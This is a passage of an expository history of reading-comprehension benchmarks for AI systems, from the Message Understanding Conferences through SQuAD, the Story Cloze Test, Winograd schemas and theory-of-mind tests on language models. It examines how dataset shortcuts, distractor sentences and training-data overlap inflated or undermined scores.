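Lehnert's group came close to doing this the following year, while preparing for MUC-4. Its system relied on a dictionary of patterns that three skilled people had spent about 1,500 hours writing. One of her students, Ellen Riloff, had written a tool, later named AutoSlog, that went through the sample texts and proposed patterns. It proposed 1,356, many of them useless, and Riloff was about to abandon it. Lehnert asked a first-year student to sort the good patterns from the bad. He finished in less than eight hours, later explaining that he had worked so fast because he assumed the task "couldn't be very important". In a trial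 run, the 375 patterns he kept gave 95% of the performance of the handmade dictionary.

The eight hours didn't include writing AutoSlog or preparing the sample texts and their answer keys. Even so, much of the skilled work that had seemed necessary in 1991 evidently wasn't. The coders who spent a year adding knowledge to FRUMP hadn't been able to work out which patterns were worth having. The result suggests that a large collection of real texts could be used to identify them, at least within one subject.

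The patterns were crude. One assumed that anything someone "placed" somewhere was a weapon in a bombing, which worked because nobody in these texts placed anything except a bomb. Another assumed that a vehicle someone was travelling in was the target of an attack. Lehnert acknowledged that her group was still fitting its program to its material, as the Yale students had done with SAM in 1975, but on a much larger scale. The important difference was that in 1992 the program then had to read 100 texts nobody in the group had seen. It achieved 47% recall.

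### The scores stop rising

The conferences continued until 1998. Chinchor, in *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2*, listed the best results from the last five. For the main task, filling in templates about events in English texts, they were:

| Conference | Subject | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-3, 1991 | Terrorism | Recall under 50%, precision under 70% |
| MUC-4, 1992 | Terrorism | F under 56% |
| MUC-5, 1993 | Joint ventures | F under 53% |
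| MUC-5, 1993 | Microelectronics | F under 50% |
| MUC-6, 1995 | Changes in company management | F under 57% |
| MUC-7, 1998 | Rocket and other vehicle launches | F under 51% |

The builders in 1991 had all been optimistic about steady progress, but these figures offer no evidence of it. They don't show a lack of progress either, because the scoring became stricter after 1991, the subjects changed, and the sites had only a month to prepare for the launch reports, compared with about six months for MUC-3.

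People still did this task far better than programs did. Marsh and Perzanowski (1998), in *MUC-7 Evaluation of IE Technology*, reported F-measures between 85% and 97% for the human annotators. On one sample article, about a Chinese rocket that exploded with a television satellite on board, two annotators scored 91% and 98%, while all but one of the systems scored between 36% and 41%.

The systems did much better on a simpler task introduced in 1995, marking names, dates and amounts of money in a text. The best system that year scored 96%, and two human annotators scored 93% and 97%. In 1998 the best system scored 93% and the annotators 97% and 98%. A program can often recognise a name from the words next to it, but it has to combine facts from several sentences to fill in an event template.

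### What the templates left out

A reader of the kidnapping report who knows that the Extraditables were drug traffickers will probably infer a motive, the senator's refusal to support talks. The report doesn't state this motive, just as Searle's story doesn't state that the man left his hamburger uneaten. But the template had no slot for a motive, so a program could ignore the last sentence without lowering its score. Ignoring the promised message to the government didn't lower its score either, although the message may have been the point of the kidnapping.

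Programs still had to make some inferences. If a report mentioned a weapon without saying that anyone had used it, the program had to decide whether it was part of the attack. But the organisers chose which inferences counted. They could have added a slot for motives, but people would have had to agree on how to fill it. Lehnert and Sundheim observed that two people would seldom agree completely even on the existing templates. They also wrote that representing everything in these texts would have required machinery far beyond the scope of the test.

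The scores treated the slots they did include as equally important. In 1992 Lehnert's system read a report about the murder of El Salvador's attorney general by a bomb on the roof of his car. It identified the bomb, the guerrillas and the victim, but missed the driver and two bodyguards. The key for this incident had 28 answers. The system gave 19, of which 17 were right and two partly right, so its recall was

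(17 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 28 = 64%,

and its precision was 95%. Lehnert reasonably argued that an attorney general matters more than a bodyguard, and that the system had understood the story better than its recall suggested. By the same reasoning, a program could score well on a story and miss its point.

Such scoring affected what people built. After MUC-3, researchers at SRI International in California were unhappy with their own results and impressed by Lehnert's comparatively simple system, which they thought was "doing the right processing". They built a new system, FASTUS, in a month and nearly matched her score in 1992. To do so, they dropped several sophisticated components, including one that inferred explanations for what a text described. This made sense for the task, but a story-understanding program would have needed that component.

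Researchers increasingly called the task *information extraction*, although the conferences kept the word "understanding" in their name. The encyclopedia article *Information Extraction, Automatic* describes the field's origins in these conferences under the heading "Language Computation Without Understanding". The claim that a program could extract information was more modest than the claims of the 1970s, and a test could support it. A program that found half of the facts about terrorist attacks could be useful to an analyst whether or not it understood them.

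When people asked Lehnert whether her 1992 system really understood, she replied that it understood terrorism "about as well as SAM understood restaurants", though it could handle far more complicated sentences and far more texts. The official test had included the phrase "the killing of two birds". The system's dictionary didn't contain the word "bird", so it classified the birds as people and recorded a murder. Lehnert thought researchers would have moved beyond such narrow domains when they had systems that could read fiction.

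## Reading tests that could be passed without reading, 1999–2023

The templates of the Message Understanding Conferences covered one kind of news at a time. Schools test reading more generally, by giving a child a short text on any subject and asking questions about it. In 1999, a year after the last conference, *Deep Read*, by Hirschman, Light and colleagues, proposed giving such tests to programs. A publisher had already written the stories, questions and answers, and it would be easy to compare the programs' performance with people's.

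The team worked at the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. The researchers bought about 120 remedial reading exercises for American pupils in grades three to six (roughly ages eight to twelve). Each exercise was a made-up news story followed by questions beginning with who, what, when, where and why. They developed their program, Deep Read, on half of the stories and kept the other half for a blind test.

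Deep Read answered a question by choosing one sentence from the story. Its simplest version ignored word order and picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question. One story is about the Library of Congress, which Thomas Jefferson helped restart after a fire by giving it 6,457 of his books. The question "Who gave books to the new library?" shares only the word "books" with the sentence about Jefferson, which has "giving" instead of "gave". If the program reduces both verbs to "give", two words match. The researchers also had it attach the same label to the word "who" and to people's names, which adds a third match.

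With additions like these, Deep Read chose a correct sentence almost 40% of the time. A random choice would have been right 4–5% of the time, since the stories averaged 20 sentences. The program did worst on "why" questions, at about 20%, partly because the answer is often a sentence that repeats few of the question's words. When the researchers worked out by hand what every pronoun referred to and gave the program the results, it found the right sentence no more often than before.

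Hirschman and colleagues called Deep Read a baseline and didn't claim that it understood anything, although they expected programs with more knowledge to reach primary-school level quickly. Their result shows that a program answering a third of the questions on a children's reading test may only be comparing words.

### Questions made from news summaries

About a hundred stories were enough for a program with handwritten rules, but neural networks needed far more examples to learn from. In 2015 researchers at the AI company DeepMind found an easy way to produce over a million questions. The news sites CNN and Daily Mail published a few bullet points summarising each article. The researchers removed a name from a bullet point, and a program had to read the article and fill in the blank.

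A program might have filled some blanks from general knowledge, for example by guessing that a sentence about a US president in 2015 was about Obama. To prevent this, the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary marker such as "entity60", so that the program would have to find the answer in the article.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, investigated how much reading the task required. They built a simple classifier that scored each name on eight kinds of clue, such as how often it appeared in the article and whether the words beside it matched the words beside the blank. The classifier got 67.9% of the CNN questions right, compared with 63.8% for the best of DeepMind's own neural networks. Chen and colleagues then built a neural network that got 73.6% right.

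They also read 100 of the CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader would have to do.

| What the question required | Questions | Neural network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words next to a name | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would work, because software had mislabelled the names | 8 | 3 |
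| Ambiguous, or too hard for a person | 17 | 1 |

In one question from the easiest group, a bullet point said it was clear that one organisation was "leaning toward" another, whose name was left blank, and the article contained the same phrase with the name included. Only two questions required more than one sentence, although connecting sentences had been the main purpose of scripts and the most serious problem for the systems of 1991. A quarter of the questions had no answer that a careful reader could be sure of, so about 75% was close to the highest score anyone could expect. The networks were good at recognising paraphrases, which is part of reading, but these questions could test little else.

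### The Story Cloze Test

In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) returned to the kind of stories that Schank's programs had read. They wanted programs to learn scripts from text, because writing them by hand took so long. An existing test showed a program a list of events from a news article and had it guess a missing one. The test was no longer informative, because a program could do extremely well by always guessing the most common events, such as somebody saying something.

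The new test, the Story Cloze Test, used five-sentence stories about everyday life. The researchers paid 932 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to write roughly 49,000 of them. For the test items, they removed the last sentence and asked other workers to write two new endings, one right and one wrong. A program had to pick the right one.

In one item, Ramona is unhappy in her job. Her employer refuses her a raise, so she searches the job advertisements and sets up an interview. In the right ending, she gets an offer for the new job with better pay. The wrong ending is "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore." Choosing correctly seems to require knowing why people look for jobs and what an interview can lead to. A program that chose at random would score 50%.

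The designers had the same person write both endings for a story, so that a program couldn't succeed by telling a good writer from a bad one. Each ending also had to include a character from the story and make sense by itself. Other workers then checked the items, and people eventually scored 100%. The designers tried a range of existing methods, the best of which scored 58.5%. For about a year nobody published a result above 60%, and the test seemed to be as hard as the designers had hoped.

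### What the endings gave away

Two groups independently found the flaw in 2017. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the endings alone. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without the first four sentences of any story. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel got 72.5% from the endings with a neural network, and only 74.7% when they added the stories. They also found that a person shown only the endings could choose correctly 78% of the time.

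The classifier used the length of the ending, short sequences of words, and sequences of four characters. It replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the word sequences with their parts of speech, so these sequences mostly captured the form of a sentence rather than what it was about.

Right and wrong endings differed in form because inventing a wrong ending is an unusual task. Wrong endings more often began with a character's name, as Ramona's does, and tended to be negative, with words like "hates" and "not". Right endings used more pronouns, contained "and" more often and were more enthusiastic. Wrong endings also mentioned pizza surprisingly often, perhaps because it came quickly to mind when workers needed to replace something in a story.

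Correct endings were about a quarter of a word longer on average and clearly more positive, but a later classifier that used only length, sentiment and grammatical complexity scored 50.3%, no better than guessing. The useful signal was spread over thousands of small patterns in wording, which the original designers could hardly have noticed by reading the items but a program could learn from examples.

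A classifier could learn the differences between right and wrong endings only from examples that included both, which helps explain why the flaw took a year to find. The official training stories had no wrong endings, so Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on the smaller development set, where workers had written a right and a wrong ending for each story, as they had for the test. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) compared training on the two sets, using a neural network and varying how much of the story it received.

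| What the network received | Trained on complete stories | Trained on pairs of endings |
|---|---|---|
| Endings only | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Endings and the fourth sentence | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| Endings and all four sentences | 62.6% | 71.6% |

Changing the training data added about 9 to 14 percentage points. Giving the network the whole story added at most two, and in the right-hand column it made the network slightly worse. Srinivasan and colleagues could not explain why the fourth sentence alone worked best, but they suggested, among other possibilities, that the workers had concentrated on that sentence when they wrote the endings. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers trained the whole-story networks only once and averaged the others over five runs, but there is no sign that the network was following the plot.

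Schwartz and colleagues also tried their method on COPA, an older test of common sense whose designers had told writers to be brief and avoid names. The method scored 53.2%, close to chance. COPA had fewer examples to learn from, but the result suggests that better instructions to writers can remove much of the problem.

### The revised test

Some of the original designers then made a new version of the Story Cloze Test, described in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018). They collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In one, workers wrote both endings as before, but had to keep them similar in length and tone. In the other, workers changed a story's real last sentence until the story no longer made sense, without just inserting "not" or changing the length by more than three words. The second method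 produced endings with slightly fewer clues about which was right. After more checking, the researchers had 1,571 test items and tried several systems on them.

| System | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Best published system, which used the whole story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Classifier that received only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Simple comparison of word meanings | 53.9% | 59.4% |
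| People | 100% | 100% |

The best system's score fell by nearly 17 points on the new items, below that of the classifier that ignored the story. The best system had probably owed much of its earlier score to the wording of the old endings. Harder items are a less likely explanation, because they should also have lowered the score of the comparison of word meanings, which rose. The best system's builders had designed it to follow a story's sequence of events, changes in mood and topic. Their claim about how it worked was true of the design, but the endings were part of the sequences it analysed, so it could also pick up their style.

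The revision only partly succeeded, because a classifier that had not seen the story still scored 64.4%, well above chance. Sharma and colleagues recommended that future versions be completely blind and that designers keep replacing the items.

### What a shortcut proves

A program can score 72.4% on the test by reading only the endings, so 50% is the wrong baseline, and a score of 75% is barely higher than a program can get without the story. Measured from 72.4%, the best system of 2017 had covered less than a fifth of the distance to the human score.

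The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that everyone who passes the test uses it. People scored 100% on the same items, and nobody concluded that they had ignored the stories. The known shortcut gets only about 72%, so it wouldn't explain a program's score of 97%. Such a program might be following the stories, or it might have found subtler clues in the endings or seen the answers before. To decide, researchers can remove the suspected clue and test the same program again, as Sharma and colleagues did, and as others later did with language models by altering stories about false beliefs.

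### Taking away the passage or the question

Other tests had similar flaws. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran partial-input tests on five popular collections of questions. They kept each system's design unchanged but trained and tested it on spoiled data. In one version, the system received the real passage with a random question. In the other, it received the real question with a random passage or, where the answer had to come from the passage, with gibberish that contained the possible answers.

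One collection, bAbI, had 20 sets of very simple stories, computer-generated from templates. Each set was meant to test a different kind of reasoning. On one set, the system scored 93% with both the passage and the question, and 91% without the passage. On several others, it did as well without the question as with it.

The Children's Book Test took 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and asked for a word missing from the twenty-first. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 52.5% with the 20 sentences and 55.7% without them. Names were harder to guess, and a stronger system's score fell from 74.9% to 50.6% without the sentences.

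The CNN test was harder to pass without the article or the question. The same stronger system scored 77.8% when given both, 38.3% without the question and 25.6% without the article. It therefore needed the article to score well, as replacing the names with markers was meant to ensure, although one sentence of the article was usually enough.

Kaushik and Lipton were most impressed by SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) had paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer was a word or phrase in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, applies the formula from the Message Understanding Conferences to the words of an answer. If the right answer is "John Elway" and a system gives "quarterback John Elway", its recall is 100%, its precision is 67% and its F1 is 80%. A good system scored 79.1%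 on SQuAD, but only 14.8% without the question and 4.0% without the paragraph.

These low figures show only that the systems needed the paragraph to answer. A system that must copy its answer from a paragraph can't do so from gibberish, however easy the question is. The systems might still have been using the real paragraph much as Deep Read did.

### One extra sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph would change a system's answers. One paragraph in the SQuAD reading test says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number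 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

The extra sentence shares the words and general structure of the question, but it is about a different person, number and game, so a reader who followed the paragraph would ignore it.

Jia and Liang produced most of these sentences automatically. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, their program first changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", so that the new sentence could not contradict the real answer. It then chose a false answer of the same grammatical type, "Central Park", and combined these into a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Finally, people corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that answered the original question.

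They tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions. In the harsher version of the test, they tried up to five extra sentences for each question and counted only the worst result. The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This method exaggerates the effect a little, because repeated attempts at a question give more chances for a mistake, and people's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. A fairer version added one sentence chosen at random, which lowered people's scores by 3.4 points, to 89.2%, and the systems' average by about 29 points, to 46.6%.

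In another version, a program searched for any ten-word strings that would confuse a system. The strings it found were gibberish, but they reused many words from the question. Adding them reduced the average score of four systems to below 7%.

These altered-item tests are stronger evidence than Kaushik and Lipton's about what the systems were doing, because the systems had the whole passage and still chose a sentence that merely resembled the question. But they don't show that the systems relied only on shared words, since the average system still got nearly half the credit with a distracting sentence in the paragraph.

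In January 2018, six months after Jia and Liang published their results, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their systems had beaten people on SQuAD. Alibaba reported that its system had given exactly the expected answer to 82.44% of the questions, and Microsoft reported 82.65%, compared with 82.30% for people. Some news headlines went further and said that computers could now read better than people.

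The companies' scores were real, but the human figure was a poor measure of how well people read. It came from grading one paid worker's answer against other workers' answers. A person who answered "Broncos" when the others had put "Denver Broncos" was marked wrong, so the figure partly measured how consistently people decide where an answer begins and ends. A system could learn where workers tended to begin and end their answers from tens of thousands of training answers. People still scored higher on F1, which gives partial credit.

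Neither company's new system was among the 16 that Jia and Liang had tested, so their results don't show how it would have handled a distracting sentence. But they do show that a system could score high on SQuAD and still misread badly, and the announcements offered no evidence besides the SQuAD scores. Later that year, SQuAD's designers released a second version that included questions the paragraph didn't answer. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) groups this version with the distracting sentences as a test for overconfidence, since a system now had to recognise when the paragraph contained no answer.

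### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that had rules against shortcuts from the start. He based it on a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd, who had built SHRDLU. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. A reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to work out who "they" are.

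Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema. In his best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large in one version and too small in the other, and the question is what "it" refers to.

Pairing the sentences blocks many shortcuts, as pairing does in Searle's two hamburger stories. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that doesn't involve the changed word.

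Levesque also excluded sentences in which the changed word gave away the answer. In one, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, but pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, but "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. Each remaining sentence had to be so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity. He argued that the resulting test would measure understanding better than Turing's because it was trivial to mark and hard to game.

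*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could produce only about three an hour, and that the standard collection never reached 300. Several people warned that clever techniques might be enough to pass the test. Douglas Hofstadter, who had popularised the term "ELIZA effect", wrote to Davis in 2011 that the test would encourage "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could solve it.

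At first the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed hard to pass without understanding the text. Six systems entered a contest in 2016. In the qualifying round, they had to work out what 60 ambiguous pronouns referred to, mostly in passages from published texts, and the best system scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the example questions already published, and did no better than chance on new ones.

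Language models then solved the Winograd Schema Challenge within about three years. Because they learn to predict words, a researcher can take a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase," and compare the probabilities the model gives the two versions. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% in May 2019 by giving a model extra training on pronouns. By November another group had reached 90.1% by training a model on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid workers. People score between about 92% and 96% in most studies.

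Nobody has found a single shortcut that explains this. Other researchers had identified 37 of the 273 standard sentences that break the rule about associated words. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and roofs are the more usual thing to repair. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about

(37 + 236 ÷ 2) ÷ 273 = 57%.

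Leaked answers can't fully explain the scores either. Davis had put the schemas on the web, so the models' training text might have included the answers, but in June 2019 a model scored 89% on a version of the challenge whose test sentences came from an unreleased collection. Special training on pronoun questions wasn't essential, since the language model GPT-3 scored 88.3% without it in 2020, though GPT-3's training text could have included the published schemas.

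Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and other supporters of the original challenge, nevertheless concluded that the models had passed the test without acquiring reliable common sense. They cited a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, who found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for lenient marking, flaws in the test sentences and overlap with training data. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it, and GPT-3 had failed on an example from Charniak's 1972 thesis.

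Levesque offered the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of understanding, but after programs passed it, its supporters decided that it wasn't one. It is fair to ask whether they would have accepted any success. Kocijan and colleagues largely admit this reversal, and say their mistake was to assume that a program must resolve pronouns as they supposed people do, by reasoning from common sense. A right answer was evidence that a program could resolve a pronoun, but they had taken it as evidence of how the program did so. Their examples of failure come from models of 2022 or earlier, so we can learn little from them about later models.

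In 2026 the leading language models score about as well as people on Winograd schemas, the Story Cloze Test and SQuAD. Most of these questions have been public for years, and their presence in training data makes the scores hard to interpret. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of small, similar questions could test common sense properly. They suggested having a program read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, but acknowledged that the answers would be much harder to mark.

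## Language models tested on short stories and whole novels, 2020–2026

SAM and FRUMP could process only stories on subjects for which someone at Yale had written a script. Instead of writing scripts, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and any information it contains about accidents, restaurants or girdles comes from that training.

A user can give a language model a newly written story on almost any subject, ask why a character did something, and usually get a relevant answer. The old complaint that story programs could handle only a narrow range of stories is therefore much weaker.

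Two other complaints have replaced it. A model may have been trained on the text or a discussion of it, so a right answer doesn't show that it can read. It may also have learned how stories of a certain type usually go, and answer accordingly even when this one goes differently. SAM had a simple form of this second fault when it gave a missing waiter as the reason for John's anger. Researchers have tested language models for both faults with stories of a few sentences about mistaken beliefs and with novels of up to 257,000 words.

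### Stories about mistaken beliefs

To explain why Lehnert's diner ate a hamburger that had been on the floor, a reader has to keep track of what the diner believed as well as what happened. Psychologists test children's ability to do this with *false-belief stories*. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. Children generally begin to answer such questions correctly at about age four. The wider ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel is called *theory of mind*.

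Another type of false-belief story is about a container with a misleading label. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model is asked what she believes is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported giving 40 stories of these two types to a series of language models. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them. A November 2022 version, GPT-3.5, solved 90%, which he compared to the level of seven-year-olds, and GPT-4 solved 95% in March 2023. He suggested that an ability like theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" as the models' language skills improved.

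A research assistant wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. But they had probably seen many stories of the same type, since psychologists have been writing about Sally and Anne since 1985. In all 40 of Kosinski's original stories, the character's belief was false. A program could have scored close to 100% by following the rule that people believe what the label says and look for things where they left them, so that score was the right baseline.

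### A transparent bag of popcorn

Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the stories so that this rule would give the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) contains four altered versions of the popcorn story and four of a story about a cat. In the cat story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. When John comes home, he should still think the cat is in the basket.

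Ullman measured the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible way of completing a sentence about the character's belief.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes him | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
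| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the box, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say that he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

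The model's answers could also depend on details unrelated to the story. Ullman had asked GPT-3.5 to complete another sentence about the transparent bag, beginning "She loves eating". It favoured "popcorn", the right answer, over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, he had reported that it favoured "chocolate", a result he traced to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences.

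Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, it has scored over 99%, but it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. His examples refute the claim that GPT-3.5 could reliably work out what characters believe, but they can't show how often it failed, because he published only some of the changes he tried.

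### Kosinski's revised test

Kosinski accepted that his first test had shortcomings and made it much stricter. His revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), paired each false-belief story with three similar ones in which the character's belief was true. In one, Sam opened the bag and looked inside before she read the label. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories, making eight, and used two prompts for each. One tested whether the model had identified what was really in the bag, and the other tested whether it had identified what Sam believed was there. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task.

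GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, a score Kosinski compared with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

Part of this fall came from the scoring. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve only

0.9¹⁶ = 0.19,

or 19% of the tasks. To solve 75% it needs to get about 98% of the individual answers right. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that GPT-3.5 may not have been as bad as 20% suggests. They also show that GPT-4 was doing more than following the rule about labels, which would have failed every task.

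So a weaker version of the original claim survived. GPT-4 could distinguish many stories about false beliefs from similar stories about true ones. But Kosinski's new stories stated that Sam had looked inside or that someone had told her what was there, whereas in Ullman's story about the cat in a transparent box, the reader has to work out that John will see the cat.

### Clever Hans

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested Ullman's changes more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. They rewrote Kosinski's 40 stories in the ways Ullman had suggested, producing 183 examples, and asked several generations of GPT models multiple-choice questions about them.

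The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when a trusted person told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them.

An older model, from 2022, had done better on some of these changes, scoring 66.7% with the transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". A program that always names the object's real location will get all the transparent-container stories right and all the original ones wrong, so these scores don't mean that the older model understood the stories better. The older GPT models were in fact worse at the originals. As the models improved at classic false-belief stories, they apparently began to answer other stories as if they were classic ones too.

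Shapira and colleagues suggested two reasons for these errors. People rarely write stories in which a character sees a bag of popcorn and correctly identifies it, so the models had learned to predict a surprise. Companies had also trained the newer models to be helpful, which may have led them to treat every detail as relevant. In most stories a misleading label does matter, or the author wouldn't have mentioned it. Schank had relied on a similar assumption in his answer to Dreyfus.

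The errors might also have had less to do with reasoning about beliefs than with working out what a person can see. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time to find which step the models were missing. They concluded that the models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this has still misread the story, but its error is closer to TALE-SPIN's gaps in everyday knowledge than to a general inability to represent what other people think.

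### People fail some of them too

Jia and Liang had tested their distracting sentences on people as well as programs, but Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, included false-belief stories in a larger comparison of language models with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones the researchers had written, people and models both scored close to 100%. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies. But the 757 people who read the altered stories failed on half of the changes.

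Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models gave wrong answers because they followed the familiar plot or because they didn't think about what transparent plastic implies. Either way, a wrong answer to one of these stories is weaker evidence against a model than Ullman supposed, since people also gave wrong answers and nobody would conclude that they have no theory of mind. Model scores as low as 0% still need an explanation, but researchers can't say that only models fail an item until they have given the same item to people.

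Another part of the study shows that scores can mislead in both directions. In a story about a social blunder, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 did worse than people on such questions, usually because it answered that the story didn't make this clear. Meta's LLaMA2, otherwise the worst of the three models in the study, did better than people.

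When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right. It had been able to draw the inference, but its earlier answers had been noncommittal. Further changes to the stories suggested that LLaMA2 simply tended to answer that characters didn't know things. That was always the right answer in the original stories, so the test had rewarded a bias, as Kosinski's first 40 stories could have done.

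### New stories for newer models

Ullman's examples were soon on the web, where later models could train on them. He apologised in a footnote for "likely shooting future researchers in the foot". A model that answers his popcorn story question correctly today may have been trained on the answer.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, avoided this problem by writing new stories with the same kinds of changes. They tested *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude, the researchers could turn the reasoning off. They tested each of seven changes with two items. A right answer with a right explanation earned full marks, and a near miss earned half.

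The models did much better on five of the changes than on the other two, in which the moved object was in plain view. The averages are:

| Model | Five other changes | Object moved in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

These models usually answered correctly when the character had written the misleading label herself or had heard the truth from a friend. GPT-3.5 had failed on both variations in 2023. The stories were new, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but they may have learned from published examples that false-belief stories sometimes contain a trick.

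Reasoning also helped. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label for it, then reads the words "nike shoes" on the box. With reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning makes a model more likely to reach answers it could already find, rather than giving it a new kind of ability.

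The stories about objects in plain view produced the same kind of error as in 2023. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. A person picturing the room will realise that Adu can see the flower as soon as he walks in.

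De Haan and colleagues thought the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. But Claude mentioned a classic task, so a simpler explanation may be that it recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer. The models did better with the transparent bag than with the visible flower, perhaps partly because of the wording. In the bag story on which de Haan and colleagues based theirs, Ullman states that you can see what is inside, whereas in his stories about the cat the reader has to infer this.

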